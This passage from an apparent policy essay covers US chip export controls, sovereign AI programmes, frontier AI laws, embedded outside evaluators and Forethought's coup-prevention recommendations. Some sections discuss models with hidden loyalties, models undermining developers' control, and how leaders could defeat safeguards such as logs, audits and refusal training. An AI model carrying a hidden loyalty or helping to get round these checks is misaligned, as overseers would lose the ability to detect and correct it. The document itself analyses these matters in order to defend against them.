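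The November 2026 rule covers computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad. A seller needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million points of processing performance. That equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). At 40% of their peak speed, that many chips would need more than ten years to do 10²⁶ operations, so a Chinese company below the threshold could rent enough computing power for small services but not for frontier training.

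The rule also applies after a sale. A data centre in Brazil that already owns American chips may need the US government's permission before it takes on a large Chinese customer. The Commerce Department used to say that renting out computing capacity was not an export, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out. It now says that renting capacity to Chinese companies has been illegal since 2023, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

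Other countries bear much of the cost. Malaysia has attracted 385.7 billion ringgit (about £71.5 billion) in data-centre investment since 2021, according to IBTimes UK's *China Threatens Retaliation as Trump's AI Chip Crackdown*. Two Malaysian companies in the industry lost nearly 20% of their market value the day after the announcement.

China's October 2025 controls had a similarly long reach. They covered any technology in which Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of the value, according to Tom's Hardware's *China suspends rare-earth export control measures* (2025). A $40,000 machine containing $40 worth of these rare earths would have needed Beijing's approval. Trump threatened a 100% tariff, but within weeks both governments had suspended their newest restrictions.

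That truce supports an objection to theories like Farrell and Newman's. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, two leading scholars of interdependence, argued that interdependence usually makes both sides vulnerable and that global networks have several hubs. They were right about the United States and China, but Malaysia and Brazil have nothing comparable to withhold. Even during the truce, China has kept its general licensing system and its ban on sales to American military users. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, quoted in VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), says the latest extension suspends the restrictions aimed at the United States but does not end China's controls.

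### Did the controls slow China down?

The controls have limited how many good chips Chinese developers can use. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that rented foreign capacity could supply a quarter of China's AI computing by the end of 2026. Chinese companies would have little reason to rent so much abroad if they could buy enough chips at home. Singh also reports a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot and two other Chinese companies developed their latest models on Nvidia chips that are illegal to export to China. If he is right, the controls don't fully work, but Chinese developers still want American hardware enough to get around them.

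DeepSeek's success in early 2025 is weaker evidence against export controls than it first appeared. The company reported training the model behind R1 on 2,048 H800s, a chip Nvidia designed for China under the looser rules of 2022. R1 therefore showed that Chinese engineers could do a lot with fairly good American chips, but it didn't show that they could manage without American chips.

There is also good evidence that the controls helped Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market fell from 95% to almost nothing, which left its former customers to Huawei, Cambricon and other local firms. American officials allowed H200 sales partly to slow China's move to its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*.

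Beijing then turned most of the chips away. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November 2026 for permission to enter mainland China, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). If one top-grade chip has the computing power of two or three H200s, that stock equals 200,000 to 300,000 top-grade chips, more than the highest estimate of Huawei's output for 2026. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products to China in one quarter, then stopped shipping them without explaining why, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

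Beijing may have had other motives. It reportedly feared hidden weaknesses in chips that had passed through the United States, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. China was also pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls, having set up a national chip fund in 2014. The controls mainly gave companies such as Alibaba, which had preferred Nvidia, a reason to help Huawei improve.

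US chip controls have probably slowed Chinese AI so far and will probably make China less dependent later, though nobody can observe how far behind China would be without them. The delay was valuable if the next three years decide who leads in AI, but if the competition lasts for decades, Washington has given China a strong reason to escape the most powerful means of pressure the US has.

### Four ways to respond

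Many governments have started "sovereign AI" programmes, which aim to give a country more control over the AI it uses.

| Programme | Money and dates | Results |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | A €200 billion target, set in February 2025, with about three-quarters from private investors | 19 publicly supported "AI factories" chosen by October 2025 |
| Gulf states | A five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, announced in May 2025, and a $1.4 trillion Emirati pledge to invest in the US | 2.2 gigawatts of data centres under construction across the Middle East |
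| India | About $1.25 billion over five years, approved in March 2024 | About 38,000 subsidized chips by late 2025 |
| China's offer to developing countries | Free model weights; users pay for computing | AI partnerships with 28 countries in July 2026 |

The European Union relies on both investment and rules. Its AI factories give universities and young companies access to public supercomputers, so people outside the largest firms also benefit. The EU has also set aside €20 billion for four or five much larger sites, which it expects private consortia to help finance and run. Its AI Act gives public authorities some say over foreign models sold in Europe, though several American companies delayed products there and cited legal uncertainty, according to Chatham House's *The US–China AI race is forcing countries to reconsider* (2025).

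Europe has a prominent AI company of its own, Mistral, and the Dutch company ASML bought about 11% of it in 2025. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google have around 70% of the European cloud market, and Chatham House expects Europe to remain dependent on them. Jupiter, the EU's most powerful supercomputer, runs on about 24,000 Nvidia chips.

In the Gulf, ruling families gain the most control. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, controls G42. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund backs Humain, and Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs both the fund and Humain. Data centres that serve foreign customers could bring these families income that doesn't depend on their citizens' work, much as oil does. If G42 became an American company, its new investors, not the Emirati public, would gain power at the ruling family's expense.

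Personal ties make it harder to see who is influencing whom. Shortly before Trump's second inauguration, Tahnoon and others agreed to pay $500 million for 49% of a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family had recently started. Trump later reported receiving $263 million from the sale. Democrats call the deal a serious conflict of interest, which the White House denies.

Data stored in only one place can also be lost in war. Strikes damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, and EnterpriseAM reports that Amazon could not restore some of the data held only there. Estonia guards against such losses by keeping copies of important government databases in Luxembourg, in a data centre that local officials can't enter without Estonian permission.

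India's public programme is small. Google alone has promised $15 billion over five years for a data-centre hub in Visakhapatnam, 12 times the programme's budget. The government uses that budget to rent computing power to researchers and start-ups for less than a dollar per chip per hour. It also gave one start-up, Sarvam AI, thousands of Nvidia chips to train models for Indian languages, and Sarvam released the models in early 2026.

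India's public payment system suggests what might happen next. Chatham House praises India and Brazil for building their own payment and identity systems for far less than rich countries spent. But two apps, Google Pay and Walmart's PhonePe, handle about four-fifths of the payments on India's system. A public system lets the state set the rules and lets new firms enter, even if foreign companies end up with most of the customers. India doesn't yet own an equivalent system in AI, because the chips are American.

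China's open-weight models give poorer countries the cheapest way to adopt AI. Wealthy Singapore has also turned to one. In November 2025 its national AI programme chose Alibaba's Qwen as the base for a model in South-East Asian languages.

The model is free, but running it requires expensive chips. One copy of a trillion-parameter model needs 13 H100s, which would cost about $400,000 at roughly $30,000 each, before electricity. Cassava Technologies, which is building AI data centres in Africa, plans to install 12,000 Nvidia chips across the whole continent. Whoever can afford the servers therefore controls the model, and that might be a university, a telephone company or the security services. If a government runs the model on Huawei's cloud, it depends on a Chinese supplier again.

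### Independence, or more customers for Nvidia

Supporters argue that national programmes spread power. If more countries have data centres and trained engineers, fewer have to accept whatever a foreign company offers. Local developers can also build for languages that American companies neglect.

Critics reply that the money countries spend on their own AI goes to the same few suppliers. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the American company Nvidia, has urged every country to build its own AI. He said in August 2025 that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $50 billion to $60 billion, of which about $35 billion goes to Nvidia. The company expected more than $20 billion from national AI programmes that financial year. Countries that bought from AMD or Qualcomm instead would still be under Washington's control, because those companies' advanced chips need the same approvals.

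Both arguments can be right, because they concern different kinds of power. Owning a data centre gives a government power over people at home who need its permission to use the centre or have to pay the prices it sets, but little power over the foreign supplier. A better measure of independence is what a country could still do a year after a supplier cut it off. Singapore could keep using its adapted version of Qwen. The Emirates would still have its chips, but it could lose the OpenAI, Microsoft and Oracle services it planned to run on them.

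Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, quoted by EnterpriseAM, thinks American cloud companies and the Gulf now depend on each other so much that neither could easily leave. That gives the Gulf some protection. But the dependence is far from equal, because Washington set an expiry date on G42's status and G42 has no similar power over Washington.

### What countries could achieve together

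Pooling chips would help most with training large models, because countries could train one strong model together instead of several weaker ones. If ten countries each owned 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, one country alone would need about 290 days to do 10²⁶ operations, and all ten together would need about 29.

Countries that depend on the leaders' systems could fund a joint effort, though the leaders spend more. Germany, Japan, India, Britain, France, Canada, Brazil and South Korea together produce about $27 trillion a year. If each spent 0.1% of its output, they would have $27 billion a year, about an eighth of what Amazon alone plans to invest in 2026. At Huang's prices, that would buy around half a gigawatt of capacity each year. A group with this budget could probably stay within a year or two of the frontier by building on open-weight models, but it would struggle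 to overtake the leaders.

Chatham House proposes something similar called "Public AI", with public models, shared infrastructure and compatible systems, though it concedes this may be a moonshot. Airbus is an encouraging precedent, but it took decades to catch up with Boeing. European governments set it up in 1970 because none of their aircraft makers could match Boeing alone, and it first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003. AI changes much faster than aircraft, so an AI project that took 33 years to catch up would be of little use.

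Governments could get results sooner by buying together. As a group, they could refuse to sign cloud contracts unless the terms let them move their data and software to another supplier and required long notice before any cut-off. When Microsoft feared losing European customers' trust in April 2025, it made them public promises, including one to respect European law. A European court couldn't stop Washington from ordering a company to cut off a customer, but a customer with a tested backup would have less to fear.

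Some middle-sized countries have chokepoints of their own. The Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan supply machines, memory, materials and processors that both rivals need. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025) understates their position when it says that middle-sized countries control neither computing power nor the leading models, so their access depends on the great powers' policies. If the four agreed to respond together when one of them was cut off, a great power would lose more by coercing any of them. But three of the four rely on the United States for their defence, and all of them use American technology that Washington can restrict.

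Partners would also have to agree where to put the machines and who could use them. The host country could seize a shared data centre in a crisis, so members would want copies of the models and the means to run them at home. Partners also disagree about rules, since the European Union wants binding ones and India prefers flexible ones. A small project to share language data and test foreign models would avoid most of these disputes and wouldn't need anyone's permission to buy chips.

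## Domestic limits on those who control the systems

Americans depend on the executives and politicians at home who control advanced AI, rather than on a foreign supplier. Laws, outside checks and technical safeguards can limit what those people do. The strength of each limit depends on who enforces it and whether the person it restrains could remove it.

### Laws for frontier developers

Congress has passed no general law on frontier AI, so the main rules for developers come from the European Union and three American states.

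| Law | Main companies covered | Start date | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties above 10²⁵ training operations | Duties in August 2025, fines in August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that train above 10²⁶ operations and have revenue above $500 million | January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
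| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Similar to California's | Partly January 2027, mostly January 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

The European Commission, which enforces the AI Act for general-purpose models, has the strongest powers. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, and order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. A chief executive can escape these powers only by pulling the company out of that market. The US government could press the Commission to use its powers leniently, and Trump has threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies.

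California's law requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. They must also report serious incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. New York and Illinois allow only 72 hours. State lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to NPR Illinois' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). Companies may therefore find it easiest to follow the same rules everywhere.

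Illinois is the first state to require independent audits every year. NPR Illinois reports that New York requires only one, when a developer first becomes large enough for the law to apply. From 2028, developers in Illinois must publish redacted summaries of their audits and give the full reports to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*. The auditors must have no financial conflicts of interest, but each company hires its own auditor, who checks whether it follows the safety framework the company wrote. TechNet, a trade group, objects that auditors would have to make subjective judgments without a national standard.

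The Illinois law also covers AI that a company uses only internally. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* explains that the framework must describe how the company protects unreleased models from unauthorized changes, including changes by insiders. This could help prevent hidden loyalties, but a company might treat any change ordered by its chief executive as authorized.

The American fines are small. A $3 million fine equals about 24 minutes of Anthropic's revenue at its rate in the third quarter of 2026. The maximum European fine for a company that earned at that rate all year would be about $2 billion. Breaking a state law could still be costly if a state counted many separate violations or the publicity drove customers away.

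### Could Washington override the states?

Company executives can't repeal a state law, but they can ask Congress to override it. The Trump administration has tried to limit state laws without waiting for Congress. Trump's December 2025 order set up a task force to sue states and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) asked for comments on a statement that federal rules override some state AI laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the FTC has this power, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

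Pressure may work even if the legal argument fails. In February 2026 the White House told Utah's Senate leader that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill requiring safety plans and incident reports. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Colorado replaced its broader AI law with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department.

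The main proposal in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat introduced in July 2026. The first version would have stopped states from adding their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports, which would probably have ended Illinois's audits. In November Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor, proposed a federal minimum instead, which would let stricter state laws stand. Her Republican co-sponsor had not agreed to the change by the end of the month.

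### Using older laws

Attorneys general can also use laws that aren't specific to AI. On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, alleging that the company had misled the public and knowingly tested dangerous models without proper safeguards. The state relies on its laws against public nuisances and unfair business practices. It wants a judge to order OpenAI to change how it works and give up profits from the risky conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Such an order could cost OpenAI far more than the fines in SB 53. OpenAI says that every major developer faces the same problem and that it has strengthened its safeguards since the attack.

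Competition law can reduce a company's power by banning exclusive contracts, blocking mergers or breaking the company up. In September 2025 an American judge barred Google from making exclusive distribution deals for its Gemini AI app as well as its search engine, in a case the Justice Department had filed almost five years earlier. An AI company could gain and lose the lead many times in five years, so competition cases are better suited to lasting advantages, such as control of cloud computing, than to a brief lead in models. The president appoints the heads of the federal competition agencies and could choose people who would be lenient towards a favoured company. States can bring their own cases, which makes it harder for a president to protect a company completely.

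### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to admit outside evaluators. This goes further than the state laws in one respect, because evaluators inside a company can watch it train a model and question the staff. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that checking only the finished model would have missed the Hugging Face attack, which arose earlier in development.

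By mid-October Anthropic had begun giving staff of METR, another nonprofit evaluator, access similar to an employee's. METR will publish its risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also hired the consultancy Accenture and pays for its work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture already has a joint business with Anthropic. However, a group of evaluators has said that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

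In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organizations. Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months, looking for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control. Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's own tests, and METR will examine misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

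Critics say the access OpenAI gives evaluators falls short of Sam Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Evaluators can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and only two of the four organizations seem free to talk to staff, according to a researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen evaluators' access over time.

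The terms on publication are better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but can't have a finding removed just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal publicly, so readers would at least know where evidence was missing.

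Staff may hesitate to talk to outside evaluators even when the rules allow it. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the reason was how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. California protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities or their managers, but this protection may not cover conversations with private evaluators.

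Nobody can force the companies to renew these arrangements. A chief executive who disliked an evaluator's findings could let the contract expire and choose someone else. From January 2027, however, Illinois will ban the companies from making material false statements about catastrophic risks. Congress or a state could make the arrangements more durable by requiring evaluators and letting a public body appoint them.

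### Limits on heads of government

A president is harder to restrain than a company's chief executive, partly because he controls many of the people who enforce the law. Legislatures can demand documents, hold hearings and withhold funding. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Their plans include investigating the federal government's use of AI for surveillance and the administration's decisions on chip exports.

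Trump could resist Congress. If an official ignored a subpoena, Congress would usually have to ask Trump's own Justice Department to prosecute or spend months in court. Trump can also veto a new law. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of the votes in each chamber, which is 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Refusing to fund an AI system is a more practical threat because one chamber can do it alone, but it works poorly if the system is cheap or part of a large budget that Congress wants to pass.

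Courts can stop illegal uses of AI even when the president's party controls Congress, as judges partly did in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. But someone has to bring a case, and people often can't sue over secret surveillance because they don't know about it. In 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the people suing couldn't prove the government was likely to intercept their messages.

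China's leaders face much weaker limits, since the Communist Party controls the legislature and the courts. In 2018 the legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to two. In *The AI Balance of Power*, Segal considers the party's stable relationship with technology companies a competitive advantage, but that relationship also leaves few people who could stop a leader from misusing the companies' systems.

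European governments have accepted some limits that a single leader can't repeal. The AI Act bans police from using live facial recognition in public places except for a short list of serious purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim. Even then the police normally need approval from a judge or another independent authority. But the Act does not cover systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does little to limit the most dangerous government uses.

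### Rules for government and military AI

Buying military AI from several suppliers prevents one company from controlling all of it. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. If one company had secretly made its system loyal to its chief executive, the other companies' systems might detect or counteract this.

Using several suppliers is a better safeguard against company executives than against a president, who could control all the systems by ordering every supplier to put his commands first. Forethought therefore also recommends that no single person should direct enough military AI to carry out a coup. Armed forces could divide control of autonomous weapons between separate commands, but the president would still be above all of them. Congress could require a second official outside that chain of command to approve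 certain domestic uses of force.

Another safeguard would be to make government AI put the law above any individual's orders. A developer could train a system to refuse a short list of clearly illegal orders, such as to prevent lawmakers from meeting or to ignore a final court judgment. In less obvious cases, the system could refer the dispute to a person and continue its routine work. Independent testers could then pose as the president, give the system illegal orders, and measure how often it obeyed.

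The Pentagon's "any lawful use" clause does not constrain the executive, because the executive's own lawyers decide what is lawful. A system built to refuse unlawful orders would refuse them even if the lawyers gave in. But a government with the model's parameters could retrain it, often with little effort, and a government without them could find a more compliant supplier. The safeguard would therefore need a law that covered every supplier and made it a crime to remove the refusals.

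### Testing the coup report's recommendations

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* combines several of these ideas with technical measures inside companies. Its recommendations address hidden loyalties, systems that obey one leader, and exclusive access to the strongest AI. A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards much more easily than others.

| Recommendation | How a leader could defeat it | What would make that harder |
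|---|---|---|
| Train AI to refuse to help with a coup | Retrain it or change supplier | The same legal duty for every supplier |
| Let independent auditors look for hidden loyalties | Keep them out on security grounds | Auditors who also report to the legislature |
| Log how staff and officials use powerful AI | Delete the logs or stop recording | Copies held by another institution |
| Share information with all major parties | Classify it | A legal right for some opposition members to see secrets |
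| Give company boards real authority | Replace or pressure the directors | Directors whom neither the chief executive nor the president can remove |

Companies could detect tampering with a finished model by calculating a digital fingerprint, a short string of characters, from its parameters and keeping copies in several places. Changing even one parameter changes the fingerprint, so anyone who recalculated it would notice. But this can't reveal a hidden loyalty that someone added before the company took the fingerprint. Forethought therefore also wants different teams to handle different stages of training and several people to check the code.

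Companies could also require several people's permission before anyone uses a powerful model without safeguards. Suppose a company has five security officers, each with an independent 30% chance of giving in if the chief executive demands access. If any one of them can grant it, there is an 83% chance that somebody will. If three must agree, the chance falls to 16%. A chief executive able to replace officers who refuse would soon get three approvals, so some of the officers should work for someone else.

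A president can also weaken an independent board's check on a favored executive, as happened at Nvidia in November 2026. Jensen Huang resigned as chief executive over a security scandal as the board reportedly prepared to remove him. On 17 November the board said it did not intend to bring him back. By 23 November it had reinstated him after pressure from Trump and Vance, according to Lau and colleagues.

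Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes, but argues that some would take more than one person to remove, such as government oversight and terms of service that a supplier enforces technically. Safeguards that impose little burden and have clear reasons behind them would also be harder to abolish without attracting attention. And a leader who never gets a clear opportunity to seize power may never try.

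This reply is more convincing about company executives than about presidents, since a government can prosecute an executive who disables the safeguards. A president may control the prosecutors, and he can present the removal of each safeguard as a reasonable response to a foreign threat. The recommendations might still give legislators, judges and officers more time to notice this. They would help most if governments adopted them before any leader had a reason to oppose them, because a leader who already relied on obedient AI could more easily refuse them.

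### Sharing access without losing control

Giving more people access to the strongest AI makes it harder for one person to gain an unbeatable advantage, but it also gives criminals and foreign spies more chances to misuse or steal the AI. Keeping the AI secret reduces those dangers but leaves fewer people able to keep its owner in check.

An invented example shows how the two risks change. Suppose each organization with a full copy of a powerful model has a 5% chance each year of having it stolen. Suppose also that if one of them tries to use the model to seize power, each of the others has a 50% chance of noticing and stopping it, and that all these events are independent.

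| Organizations with a copy | Chance that nobody stops the attempt | Chance of at least one theft in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 5% |
| 2 | 50% | 10% |
| 3 | 25% | 14% |
| 5 | 6% | 23% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 40% |

Going from one organization to five removes most of the danger from a single owner, but going on to ten adds little more protection and raises the chance of theft to 40%. The right number depends on the true probabilities, which nobody knows. The example also assumes that the organizations are independent. Five agencies that all answered to the president would protect people much less than five independent ones.

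Organizations can also share access to a model without copying it. An auditor or legislator could use it on the developer's computers while the developer and an outside body recorded the requests. A thief who stole a user's password might misuse the model for a while but wouldn't get its parameters. The arrangement still depends on the developer, who could cut off access just when the overseers needed it. A second copy at a secure public institution would solve that problem but give spies another target.

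Forethought recommends different rules for AI with different abilities. Developers should usually give a wide range of groups, including opposition parties, access to AI that gives strategic advice. They should give strong hacking tools first to the people who defend important systems. Several government bodies should oversee military AI without making it public. A company's employees and auditors should have access to the AI that does its research. But a single model may have all these abilities, so the developer would have to block some of them for each group of users, and the blocks could fail.

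Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist have written that a safer future is one in which power is widely distributed and society becomes better at withstanding AI's dangers, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). They compare this to making driving safer with better roads and seat belts. The comparison works best for dangers that people have time to adapt to, and less well for a biological weapon, which could kill many people before anyone had built a defence. Publishing a model's parameters would spread power most widely, but anyone could then remove its safeguards.

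Companies can also use security as a reason to avoid scrutiny. In early October 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors. Anthropic says that evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports. OpenAI says it wants only to remove confidential details. Trade secrets are a real concern, but an outsider often can't tell whether a company is withholding a trade secret or evidence of a danger. An independent official who could read the full report and check each deletion would protect both the company and the public.

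Some measures reduce the risk of both foreign theft and domestic misuse. If no one can copy or alter a model alone, a foreign spy who recruits a senior employee will struggle to steal it, and a chief executive will struggle to give it a hidden loyalty. Keeping records of who uses the model without safeguards also reduces both risks.

### Do limits slow a country down?

Opponents of these limits argue that a country shouldn't impose them while its rivals are racing. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, an American trade group, estimates that overriding state AI laws would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster use of AI, and the estimate depends on the group's own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. The estimate also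 covers state AI laws in general, so it doesn't measure the cost of auditing a few frontier developers.

The available figures suggest that outside checks cost the largest companies little relative to their revenue. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years. Anthropic's minimum would average $200 million a year, about 0.3% of its annual revenue at the rate it reached in the third quarter of 2026, and that spending covers more than evaluation. Audits also take up researchers' time, which is harder to measure and may matter more to a company in a close race.

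OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill, which passed the state House 110 to 0, according to CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*. They would probably have opposed the audits if they had expected them to erase their lead over Chinese companies. Established companies sometimes support rules that hurt smaller competitors, but the bill's strictest duties don't apply to companies with revenue below $500 million.

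California has continued to attract AI investment since SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It drew $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that year, more than all other states combined, according to a report cited by the Los Angeles Times. About half was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, so the total is weak evidence of how the law affected smaller companies. It also doesn't show how much investment would have come without the law. Abiri argues that clear rules can even speed up development by reducing uncertainty, but these figures can't be used to test that.

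A country can check AI models before release and still compete. Many Chinese chatbots must pass a security assessment first, yet China's developers remain only months behind American companies.

Uncertain and arbitrary rules may do more harm than predictable ones. When the US government made Anthropic suspend two models in June 2026, the company lost more than two weeks of sales from them, though it had broken no published standard. Segal warns that a government that politicizes its relations with AI companies could slow innovation and make foreign customers distrust American technology. Clear limits on the government could therefore help a country compete.

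A rule that made developers wait for approval before every large training run would cause delays that add up. None of the four laws requires this. Developers can publish a safety framework, report accidents and let an auditor in while training continues.
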